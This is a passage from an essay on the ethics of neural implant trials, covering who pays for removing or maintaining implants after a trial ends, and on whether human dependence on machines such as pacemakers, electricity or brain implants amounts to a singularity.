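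Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues want researchers to settle these matters before they operate on anyone. A trial should start only if there is enough money for participants to leave it, whether they want the implant removed or want to keep it. The plan should cover spare parts and repair knowledge, and insurance should cover the maker's bankruptcy. They also favour standard hardware that would work with newer devices, which might address Ellis's complaint. Zhao and Lin would ask participants about removal again once they had lived with the device. They would normally let those who had come to depend on it keep it, if this was safe and someone could maintain it.

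Practice lags well behind these proposals. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* found that Dutch research ethics committees seldom discussed removing the implants. UNB reports that Gabriel Lázaro-Muñoz, a researcher at Harvard, was bringing device makers and policymakers together to work on support after trials until the American government cancelled his grant.

Some clinicians and ethicists have argued that researchers shouldn't have to pay for removing an implant if the cost would make the research unsustainable. Hansson objects in *The ethics of explantation* that this puts a project's finances ahead of its participants' basic rights. The sums support his objection, at least for small trials. If a battery lasts four years and costs $15,000 to replace, thirty years of replacements come to $105,000 a person. For all 15 people in the NeuroVista trial, that would be about $1.6 million,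 compared with the roughly $70 million the company had spent developing and testing the device. Someone would also have to keep making the batteries, which might cost more than fitting them.

It would make sense for sponsors to set this money aside before a trial starts, and for makers of approved implants to pay into a shared fund for each one they sell. Makers could also leave their designs and software with a third party, who would release them if the company closed. A shared fund works well when companies fail one at a time, but it would run short if investors lost interest in the whole industry at once. With 80 million users, governments would probably have to guarantee it.

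### Whether being unable to live without machines marks a singularity

The Conversation's article, which defines the singularity as humans becoming inseparable from machines, suggests that dependence on brain implants could change us irrevocably even if the machines never became conscious or took control. It also raises the possibility that we wouldn't notice, which is plausible because city dwellers already depend on machines to stay alive.

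Bodily dependence on a machine does not by itself mark a singularity, since people have depended on pacemakers for decades. In 1958 Arne Larsson, a Swede whose heart kept stopping, became the first person to receive an implanted pacemaker. It failed within hours, but he went through more than twenty others and lived until 2001, when he died at 86. For much of that time he could not have survived without a pacemaker, yet he lived much as other people did. Millions of people now have pacemakers, and some would faint or die within seconds if theirs stopped.

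Electricity is a stronger candidate, because whole societies depend on it. When New York lost power for about a day in August 2003, roughly 90 more people died than usual, according to a study by Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell. Electricity also transformed how people lived and worked, but lights, motors and telephones brought about that change. The dependence came later, as people threw out their oil lamps and built towers that were useless without lifts. Dependence shows that a technology has become part of ordinary life, but not that it has broken the earlier pattern of human affairs.

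Perhaps the definition means something more personal. Without his pacemaker, Larsson would still have been himself for as long as he lived, whereas Leggett felt that she had lost part of who she was when she lost her implant. But her implant only read her brain and warned her of seizures. It didn't make her more intelligent than other people, and if everyone with epilepsy had one, their lives would be much better but the world would otherwise be the same.

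A singularity could also happen without people becoming inseparable from the computing. Engineers might wear headbands that made them superintelligent at work and return to ordinary intelligence when they took them off to go home. If they used each headband to design a better one, they could start an intelligence explosion while remaining free to stop using the headbands at any time.

Inseparability matters more as a sign of whether people could turn back. Suppose enhanced engineers redesigned the power grid and the hospitals so thoroughly that nobody without an implant could run them. People who had never had an implant would then depend on those who did, and a faulty update could leave a country with nobody able to supply electricity. That would be good evidence of a new level of organisation, since the members could no longer manage without the whole. For this to happen, a large number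 of people would have to be unable to do without their implants, and institutions would have to stop working for anyone without one.
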